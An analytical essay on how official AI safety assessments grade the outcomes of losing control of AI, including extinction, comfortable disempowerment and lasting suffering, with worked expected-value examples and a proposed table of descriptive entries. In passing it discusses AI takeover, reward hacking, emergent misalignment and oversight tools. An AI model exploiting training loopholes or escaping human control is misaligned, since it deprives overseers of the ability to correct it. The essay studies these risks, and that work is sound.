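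Some classifications would probably have passed most of the tests. Bostrom's papers have been very influential in research on existential risk, and Sotala and Gloor set out definitions, compare moral theories and discuss uncertainty about whether software can suffer. The source rules may have discouraged the report's writers from citing such work, but the writers could still have cited it for its vocabulary without endorsing any forecast.

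### Was the literature too thin?

In 2026 Bengio and colleagues listed a lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps in research on loss of control. Threat modelling means working out step by step how a harm could happen. Without it, writers have little basis for describing how people would live after losing control of AI.

The 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, one of the best-known sources on expert opinion, also uses very few categories. It is a single sentence of 22 words, and extinction is the only AI outcome it names. Its organisers kept it short, which helped people with different views to sign it, but signatories who feared permanent powerlessness more than extinction could not record this.

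The second source is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of AI researchers by the research project AI Impacts. The median answers to its question about extinction or severe disempowerment were between 5% and 10%, depending on the phrasing. Because the question combined the two outcomes, summaries of the survey cannot give a separate estimate for each.

Another question in the survey asked about the long-term effects of AI on a five-step scale from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad outcome. This scale grades severity only roughly, because everything worse than "on balance bad" falls into the same step, including extinction, permanent disempowerment and a future full of suffering.

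The literature is therefore thin on evidence and opinion about each kind of outcome, but not on the kinds themselves. Bostrom published his first classification in 2002, and the term "suffering risk" is about a decade old. Nor was the writing team unfamiliar with finer distinctions, since Kasirzadeh and two of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment* belonged to the writing group for the 2026 edition. (The edition doesn't show which sections they worked on.)

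This explanation has more support than the other four, because the same broad categories appear in the research that the writers were summarising. It accounts well for why the report gives no probabilities or descriptions for individual outcomes. It doesn't explain why the report never lists the possible outcomes, since a list would need only a paragraph and existing definitions.

### Did the ban on policy advice matter?

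Bengio stated the neutrality rule explicitly in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a post on his website, where he wrote that the interim report made no policy recommendations "as requested". In the interim report, he left policymakers to judge how much caution to apply when a risk remained ambiguous.

A report can grade an outcome without recommending a policy. The UK's National Risk Register scores disasters from 1 to 5 but doesn't prescribe how much to spend on each. A doctor can describe an illness as fatal or temporary and leave the patient to choose a treatment. The rule against policy recommendations would prevent the report from setting an acceptable level of risk, but not from explaining whether people could recover from an outcome.

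The writers have sometimes made strong judgements despite aiming for neutrality. The interim report concludes that the precautionary principle implies an "urgent need" to build consensus and put resources into addressing the risks, which comes close to advice. The *Science* paper made many recommendations, yet it graded outcomes just as coarsely.

The ban may still have had an indirect effect, by making it easier for writers to overlook that "marginalisation" could mean several things. Someone who has to recommend how to divide a budget must compare outcomes, and would soon notice the ambiguity. This is a plausible inference about how people work, but nothing in the published rules confirms it.

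### Did the writers avoid value judgements?

The interim report acknowledges that severity depends partly on values. Its section on risk management says that people must judge by human values whether an outcome is undesirable, and adds: "Various stakeholders may disagree how undesirable any particular outcome is." It also calls "risk" and "safety" contentious concepts, since one might ask "safe to whom?" The report follows neither remark with a discussion of how bad the different results of losing control would be.

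It would be understandable for the report to avoid such judgements, because it is written for the governments of both democracies and states without free elections. They might not agree that a permanent end to self-government would be nearly as bad as mass death. The UN panel's summary suggests that this obstacle can be overcome. It warns of authoritarian capture and weaker democratic accountability, even though the panel includes people from China, Russia and the United Arab Emirates. The members serve as individuals, however, which may make such language easier to accept.

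Wanting to avoid value judgements is a good reason not to rank marginalisation against extinction, but a much weaker reason not to describe marginalisation. The report already makes some value judgements, such as calling an outcome "severe" and counting trauma and loneliness as harms.

The interim report warns that the risks an assessment identifies are "highly influenced by who is at the table", which could apply to its own drafting. The contributors have mostly been computer scientists, along with economists, lawyers, social scientists and a few philosophers. Many are experts on whether an AI system could escape control, but far fewer have studied how to compare the futures that might follow. This mix of expertise may have shaped the text more than any formal rule did, though the lists of contributors aren't enough to prove it.

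### What studies of climate assessment add

The UK government said the report's principles drew on best practice at bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for the UN. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) also argued that experience with climate policy shows the value of a shared scientific picture when countries have different interests and values. Researchers have studied climate assessments for much longer than AI assessments, and some have concluded that the climate assessment process plays down the worst possibilities.

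Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues published the best-known version of this argument in 2013. They compared climate projections with later observations and found that scientists had more often predicted too little change than too much. They called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and suggested that it came partly from the norms of science. Scientists value restraint and scepticism, so they want more support for a dramatic claim than for a modest one.

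The IPCC's 2007 sea level projections show how this can happen without anyone suppressing a finding. The IPCC projected a rise of 18–59 centimetres by the 2090s, but the range excluded possible rapid changes in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica because scientists had no agreed way to estimate them. The IPCC acknowledged the omission, but a reader who remembered only the range would have missed the part of the problem that could turn out worst.

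The 2026 section on loss of control may have a similar gap. It covers the tested capabilities of AI systems in detail but barely covers what would follow a loss of control. Writers under pressure to be rigorous might well focus on what they can measure. But the cases differ in three important ways.

- **Government approval.** Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. The International AI Safety Report has no such step, so any softening that comes from government negotiation shouldn't carry over. The scientific norms that Brysse and colleagues describe still could.
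- **A way to check.** Researchers could compare climate projections with what happened later. Nobody can do this for a loss of control that has never occurred, so there is no way to show that the report underestimates it.
- **The direction of the complaint.** The report names human extinction, which is hardly the least dramatic outcome available, and its only recorded dissenter thought it too negative.

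Brysse and colleagues also studied amounts, such as degrees of warming and centimetres of sea level. An assessment could estimate the amount of harm perfectly and still not distinguish death from powerlessness.

*Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper by Luke Kemp and colleagues, bears more directly on the question of categories. It argues that researchers had neglected catastrophic climate change, including the chance of worldwide collapse or human extinction, for several reasons: international targets had focused attention on lower levels of warming, scientists were reluctant to seem alarmist, the IPCC's consensus process could reinforce that reluctance, and complex risks were harder to study. The causes are similar for the AI report, where a lack of research and the habits of researchers also seem to matter more than any single rule.

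Kemp and colleagues then proposed numerical definitions. A "global decimation risk" is the probability of losing at least 10% of the world's population, together with severe disruption to critical systems such as food. For a "global catastrophic risk", the threshold is 25%. In a world of about 8 billion people, these thresholds are roughly 800 million and 2 billion deaths. They defined societal collapse and extinction separately. They also asked the IPCC for a special report on catastrophic climate change, so they thought a consensus body could handle the subject.

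Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that catastrophic risks should be "neither understated nor overstated". They argued that climate research already relied too heavily on a scenario with implausibly high emissions, and so overrepresented extremes rather than neglecting them. Kemp and colleagues answered that catastrophic risks were plausible, safe to study and still neglected.

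Both sides could be partly right, because a study can assume very high emissions without examining famine, war or the collapse of a state. Research on AI has a similar imbalance, in that human extinction is among the most widely discussed outcomes, and the 2023 statement drew more attention to it, but little research has examined how people would live if they lost control of AI and survived.

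## Whether official assessments should separate more kinds of bad outcome

Suppose that AI could contribute to any of these four invented outcomes:

- A pandemic kills ten million people, and society recovers within a few years.
- Every human dies, and no AI systems carry on afterwards.
- People live comfortably, but AI systems make every important decision and nobody can ever change that.
- Survivors of an AI takeover, or digital minds that can suffer, live in lasting misery.

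The table grades the outcomes by the International AI Safety Report's wording, California's threshold for deaths and monetary damage, and Bostrom's and Ord's classes. It assumes that AI caused the harm in a way that California's law covers.

| Outcome | Report's wording | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Bostrom | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Severe | Catastrophic | Endurable, so not existential | Not existential |
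| Extinction | Severe; "extinction" | Catastrophic | Human extinction | Extinction |
| Comfortable powerlessness | Severe; "marginalisation" | No grade | Flawed realisation, or no catastrophe | Unrecoverable dystopia, or no catastrophe |
| Lasting misery | "Marginalisation" for survivors; no term for digital minds | Catastrophic if it seriously injures enough people; no grade for digital minds | Flawed realisation | Unrecoverable dystopia |

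California's threshold puts the pandemic and extinction in the same grade. The pandemic kills 200,000 times as many people as the threshold requires, and extinction, in a world of 8 billion, kills 160 million times as many. Comfortable powerlessness gets no grade, because nobody dies, gets hurt or loses property. If the AI systems made people richer, a measure based on money would record an improvement.

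The report's wording separates the pandemic from extinction, but "marginalisation" could describe both the comfortable people and the miserable survivors. The report has no term for miserable digital minds, which could exist even while humans were thriving.

The philosophers' classes leave out the pandemic on purpose. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom plotted the world's population over the last century and noted that the Spanish flu and both world wars barely show. But his scheme and Ord's can each put a future of comfortable powerlessness in the same class as one of lasting misery. Bostrom also considered his four classes "of comparable seriousness", since each could involve a similarly enormous loss of future value. That makes sense if the alternative to a good future is nearly worthless, but less so if it is much worse than nothing.

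A future in which people are comfortable but powerless may not fit either scheme. Bostrom used "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that began on Earth, which could include AI systems. If the AI rulers created something of great value, humanity in this sense might have fulfilled its potential, even though people were only comfortable bystanders. Ord's dystopias have "little or no value", but billions of contented lives presumably have some value.

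### When the grade changes a decision

Imagine that a government can afford one of two measures, which cost the same. One cuts the chance of extinction by 1 percentage point. The other cuts the chance of lasting misery by 0.5 points. Multiplying each reduction by the badness of the outcome gives the expected harm that the measure prevents. If extinction counts as 100 units of harm, the results are:

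| Misery compared with extinction | Extinction measure prevents | Misery measure prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad (100 units) | 0.01 × 100 = 1 | 0.005 × 100 = 0.5 |
| Twice as bad (200 units) | 0.01 × 100 = 1 | 0.005 × 200 = 1 |
| Five times as bad (500 units) | 0.01 × 100 = 1 | 0.005 × 500 = 2.5 |

The misery measure is better only if misery is more than twice as bad as extinction. An assessment that gives both outcomes its top grade without distinguishing them further encourages readers to use the first row, and so to fund the extinction measure every time.

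"Twice as bad" is easier to judge when losses are measured from a good future. If a good future is worth 100 and extinction 0, extinction loses 100, and a miserable future worth −100 loses 200, twice as much. The choice therefore depends on whether lasting misery is further below non-existence than a good future is above it. People who expect the future to be wonderful may say no, while people who believe no happiness can outweigh torture will say yes.

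Often the severity grade doesn't affect which measure is better. If one measure reduced both risks by more than the other did, it would be the better choice however bad people thought misery was.

A threshold based on deaths and money causes a bigger error when the outcome is comfortable powerlessness. That outcome counts as zero harm, so a measure that cut its probability by 20 percentage points would prevent 0.2 × 0 = 0 units of harm and would rank below any measure that prevented one serious blackout.

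Dividing outcomes into existential catastrophes and everything else can also mislead. Forethought gives the example of a world in which terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the danger, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, which would make the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasted. If a good future is worth 100, the expected values are:

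- without the world government: 0.99 × 100 = 99
- with the world government: 1 × 95 = 95

Someone who only wanted to minimise the risk of existential catastrophe would choose the world government, although it is worse by 4 units. This result depends on the assumption that the loss of freedom reduces the future's value by 5%. If the reduction were less than 1%, the world government would be better. But an assessor who recorded only the risk of extinction would have no reason to estimate that loss.

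### What finer grades would add

*Prioritization of risks from artificial intelligence* (2026) reports an attempt to collect expert judgements for decisions like these. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts usually answer questions over several rounds and see one another's responses. It starts from the premise that managing risk requires knowing which risks are most severe and who is most vulnerable.

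Broad categories make such judgements hard to interpret. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment above 10%. Yet only 38% gave a chance of at least 10% to "extremely bad" long-term outcomes, which the survey illustrated with extinction. If disempowerment as severe as extinction is extremely bad, at least as many respondents should have given the broader category that chance. The wording of the questions may have affected the answers, and some respondents may not have thought of disempowerment as an extremely bad outcome until a question mentioned it.

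Whether people can undo an outcome affects both when a government should act and how much it should spend. Suppose a new AI system would bring benefits worth 1 unit a year but has a 10% chance of a hidden fault that does 5 units of damage a year. Trials would reveal any such fault but take five years, so waiting for the results would mean losing about 5 units of benefit.

- If people could remove a faulty system after two years, the expected damage from going ahead is 0.1 × 5 × 2 = 1 unit, and waiting isn't worth it.
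- If nobody could ever remove it, the expected damage over a century is 0.1 × 5 × 100 = 50 units, and waiting is clearly better.

The damage per year is the same in both cases, so a scale that graded only annual damage would miss the reason to wait.

The 2026 edition's definition of loss of control includes both cases where recovery is extremely costly and cases where it is impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on how to respond when AI escapes control, separates the two. Responders can still act in the first case, but only prevention could have helped in the second. The paper adds that even cases where recovery is impossible would vary in severity and would not always lead to extinction.

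In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes. They link severity partly to whether people preserve their capacity to recover. A government can protect that capacity in advance, for example by keeping enough trained staff to run a power grid by hand.

Permanence also matters to people who haven't decided what they value. Bostrom argues that because humanity may be confused about what makes a future good, it should keep its ability to find out and to change course. Someone unsure whether a comfortable life without power would be bad might accept a ten-year trial of AI government, but would have good reason to refuse AI government that could never end. Forethought suggests applying this idea to major international laws by including clauses that require countries to reauthorise them.

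Another argument is that people rarely study outcomes that nobody has named. Loss of control has an established name, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) devotes a section to assessing this risk. Research on suffering outcomes is a much smaller field. The Center on Long-Term Risk sought $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget and planned to hire a handful of people, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025).

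Even so, that small field's work has proved useful outside it. The Center studies how AI models come to adopt malicious personas, because it thinks these especially increase the risk of suffering outcomes. Its researchers collaborated on the original paper about emergent misalignment, in which models trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour become malicious more generally. They also led work on "inoculation prompting", a simple training technique for preventing this. Anthropic found that the technique helped against reward hacking, where a model exploits loopholes in its training, and the misalignment that can result. Reward hacking is a much more common problem than the suffering outcomes the researchers began with.

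This is only indirect evidence about official reports, since the Center didn't need a government to name suffering outcomes. Nobody seems to have shown that a paragraph in an official assessment would attract researchers or money.

### Would the same safeguards prevent every outcome?

If one set of safeguards protected people from all these outcomes, governments could fund it without deciding which outcome was worst. Much current work comes close to this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes tools for examining a model's internal components, methods for using some AI systems to oversee others, and monitoring of models' written reasoning. These all aim to keep AI systems under control, so they would help whether losing control led to death, powerlessness or misery. *The case for suffering focused AI governance* argues that suffering should receive more attention, but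 acknowledges that many of the relevant measures overlap with mainstream proposals.

The overlap is incomplete, however. *Gradual Disempowerment* emphasises that people could slowly lose influence even if each AI system is aligned with its designers' intentions. In an automated economy, every system could do exactly what its owner wanted while people as a whole lost power. The paper also acknowledges that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this, which is a reason to study it separately.

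The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* argues that work on alignment may sometimes make outcomes involving suffering more likely. A cruel dictator could make better use of an AI system that reliably followed orders. An AI system with ordinary human values might spread life through space without preventing that life from suffering.

There could also be a "near miss", in which a system learns to care about suffering but with one crucial error, and so might try to increase it. A system that learned completely the wrong goals would be unlikely to create suffering deliberately, because most goals an AI system might have are indifferent to suffering. OpenAI once had a harmless near miss when it tried to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, and a bug made the model maximise them instead.

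How much this should worry a government depends on the probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that alignment research cuts the chance of extinction from 10% to 5% but raises the chance of lasting misery from 0.1% to 0.2%. Extinction becomes less likely by 5 percentage points and lasting misery more likely by 0.1, so the research is worthwhile unless misery is more than 50 times as bad as extinction. Many people who worry about suffering would still support it, though those who give absolute priority to preventing torture would not.

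Some measures help mainly against particular outcomes. The Center on Long-Term Risk favours research on how powerful AI systems could avoid destructive conflicts with one another, which would do little to stop terrorists from releasing an engineered virus. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (Jon Leighton and David Veldran, 2026) warns about AI systems that are aligned with flawed human values and expand practices such as factory farming. Better alignment with existing values would not prevent that. Human control would also not be enough to protect digital minds if humans chose to exploit them.

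For the next few years, the argument from shared safeguards still seems fairly strong, because these safeguards are unfinished and more work on them would reduce several risks at once. The argument will weaken if governments have to choose between more specialised measures.

### Thin evidence and contested values

There is very little evidence about the rarer outcomes, and no direct evidence of the worst suffering outcomes. The Center on Long-Term Risk concedes that these seem much less likely than extinction. Most intelligent agents would have reasons to shape the future for purposes other than increasing suffering. A scientific report could reasonably decide that there is too little evidence to assess these outcomes separately.

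But the evidence about extinction is also thin. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) sets out conditions that a model would have to meet before researchers could use it to study the subject. Models that met them all might be too complex to analyse rigorously, so extinction caused by AI could be "invisible to existing scientific methods". The paper adds that researchers might still make progress by splitting the question into smaller, independent ones. The International AI Safety Report includes extinction anyway, and it could include other outcomes if researchers have described a mechanism for them and some experts take them seriously. This standard would exclude most science-fiction scenarios, although experts would disagree about borderline cases.

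Ethical disagreement is harder to overcome. Bostrom's classes of extinction and permanent stagnation are purely descriptive, but his class of flawed realisation, like his earlier "shrieks", depends on a value judgement. An official body that ranked misery against extinction would take a side in an old philosophical dispute on behalf of governments that had never agreed on an answer.

If an official report graded lasting misery as far worse than extinction, somebody might draw the dangerous conclusion that extinction was an acceptable way to prevent it. Bostrom notes that one existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented another that was certain to happen and would have been worse. Leighton and Veldran, who want governments to prioritize preventing suffering, include the "benevolent" elimination of sentient life in their table of dangers.

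The best answer is again to describe outcomes without ranking them. Greaves considers whether philosophers could define existential catastrophe in more purely descriptive terms. Like the present wording, this approach still involves values, because an assessor has to decide that hunger is worth recording and the loss of an art form isn't.

Some descriptions would cause little controversy. Bostrom gives the example of a small human population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while powerful technology goes unused, and he thinks nearly everyone would regard this as terrible. Fuller descriptions would also suit critics who want the public to have more influence over these judgements, because people can't choose between outcomes that nobody has explained to them.

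### Credibility and present harms

Officials might take a government-backed report's chapter on cyberattacks less seriously if the report also had a section on the suffering of digital minds. Ireland's nominee had already criticised the interim report as too negative, and it had no such section. Categories also tend to multiply. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists suffering risks separately from extinction, then adds "ikigai risks", named after the Japanese word for a person's purpose in life, in which people are safe and comfortable but have nothing meaningful left to do. The idea is worth discussing, but an assessment with a separate category for every unwelcome future would be too long for ministers to read.

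Speculation can also take attention away from people AI is harming now. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), many supporters of unconstrained development present human-level AI as the moment when "all questions of political governance are reconfigured". An official who accepted that view might see little point in fixing a biased welfare algorithm this year.

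This is a better argument against adding new speculative risks than against explaining the ones already in the report. The International AI Safety Report already warns of the marginalisation of humanity, and adding a sentence on what that could mean would not make the warning more speculative.

Separating kinds of harm could also help with present problems. If every section had to state what happened to the people affected, the 2026 edition's section on jobs might have kept the 2025 edition's evidence on deaths and depression. Many of the problems Leighton and Veldran want governments to assess are familiar, including unemployment, surveillance at work and addictive products.

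Digital minds are the hardest case because nobody knows whether they could suffer, and mentioning them could make an official report somewhat less credible to readers who find the idea absurd. A short note that the question is open would carry less of that risk than a full category, and it would be more accurate than leaving readers to assume the question is settled.

### A modest change

The International AI Safety Report could keep its three groups of risks and add a few standard entries to each section. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found that neither research on AI nor practice in other safety-critical industries supported a common, clear definition of loss of control that people could act on. A report with contributors from many countries would be a good place to agree on some basic terms. For loss of control, the entries might look like this:

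| Entry | Possible answers | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | A range, or unknown | From none to everyone |
| Reversibility | Recoverable, recoverable at extreme cost, permanent, or unknown | Recoverable at extreme cost, or permanent |
| Who decides afterwards | The public, a small group, AI systems, nobody in particular, or unknown | Unknown |
| Condition of survivors | Much as now, worse, miserable, or unknown | Unknown |

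The entry on who decides is needed to show that comfortable powerlessness is a bad outcome. Without it, that outcome would appear as "no deaths, permanent, much as now", which sounds good. With all four entries, comfortable powerlessness would differ from lasting misery in the last row and from extinction in the first.

The eight risks in the 2026 edition would need 32 short entries, which would fit on about a page. Many would be "unknown", which might embarrass the writers but would show governments and funders where research is missing. For readers who skip tables, the section on loss of control could include a version in words: "Loss of control could kill everyone or nobody. People might regain control only after extreme losses, or never. Survivors could live comfortably, in poverty or in misery, and there is little evidence about which is more likely."

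The entries would have no scores or totals. Some readers would rank the outcomes anyway, but they already do that with less information. A government that wanted a ranking could supply its own values and, as in the example of the two measures, work out how much worse one outcome would have to be than another to change its decision.

Reversibility could also change from one edition to the next. *Why do we need social singularity?* quotes Krook, who expects a "slow and irrevocable decline" in human autonomy that eventually reaches a tipping point, after which AI systems control society. If people do lose control gradually, there should be a period when they can still recover it, though with increasing difficulty. Changing an entry from "recoverable" to "recoverable at extreme cost" would warn governments during that period.
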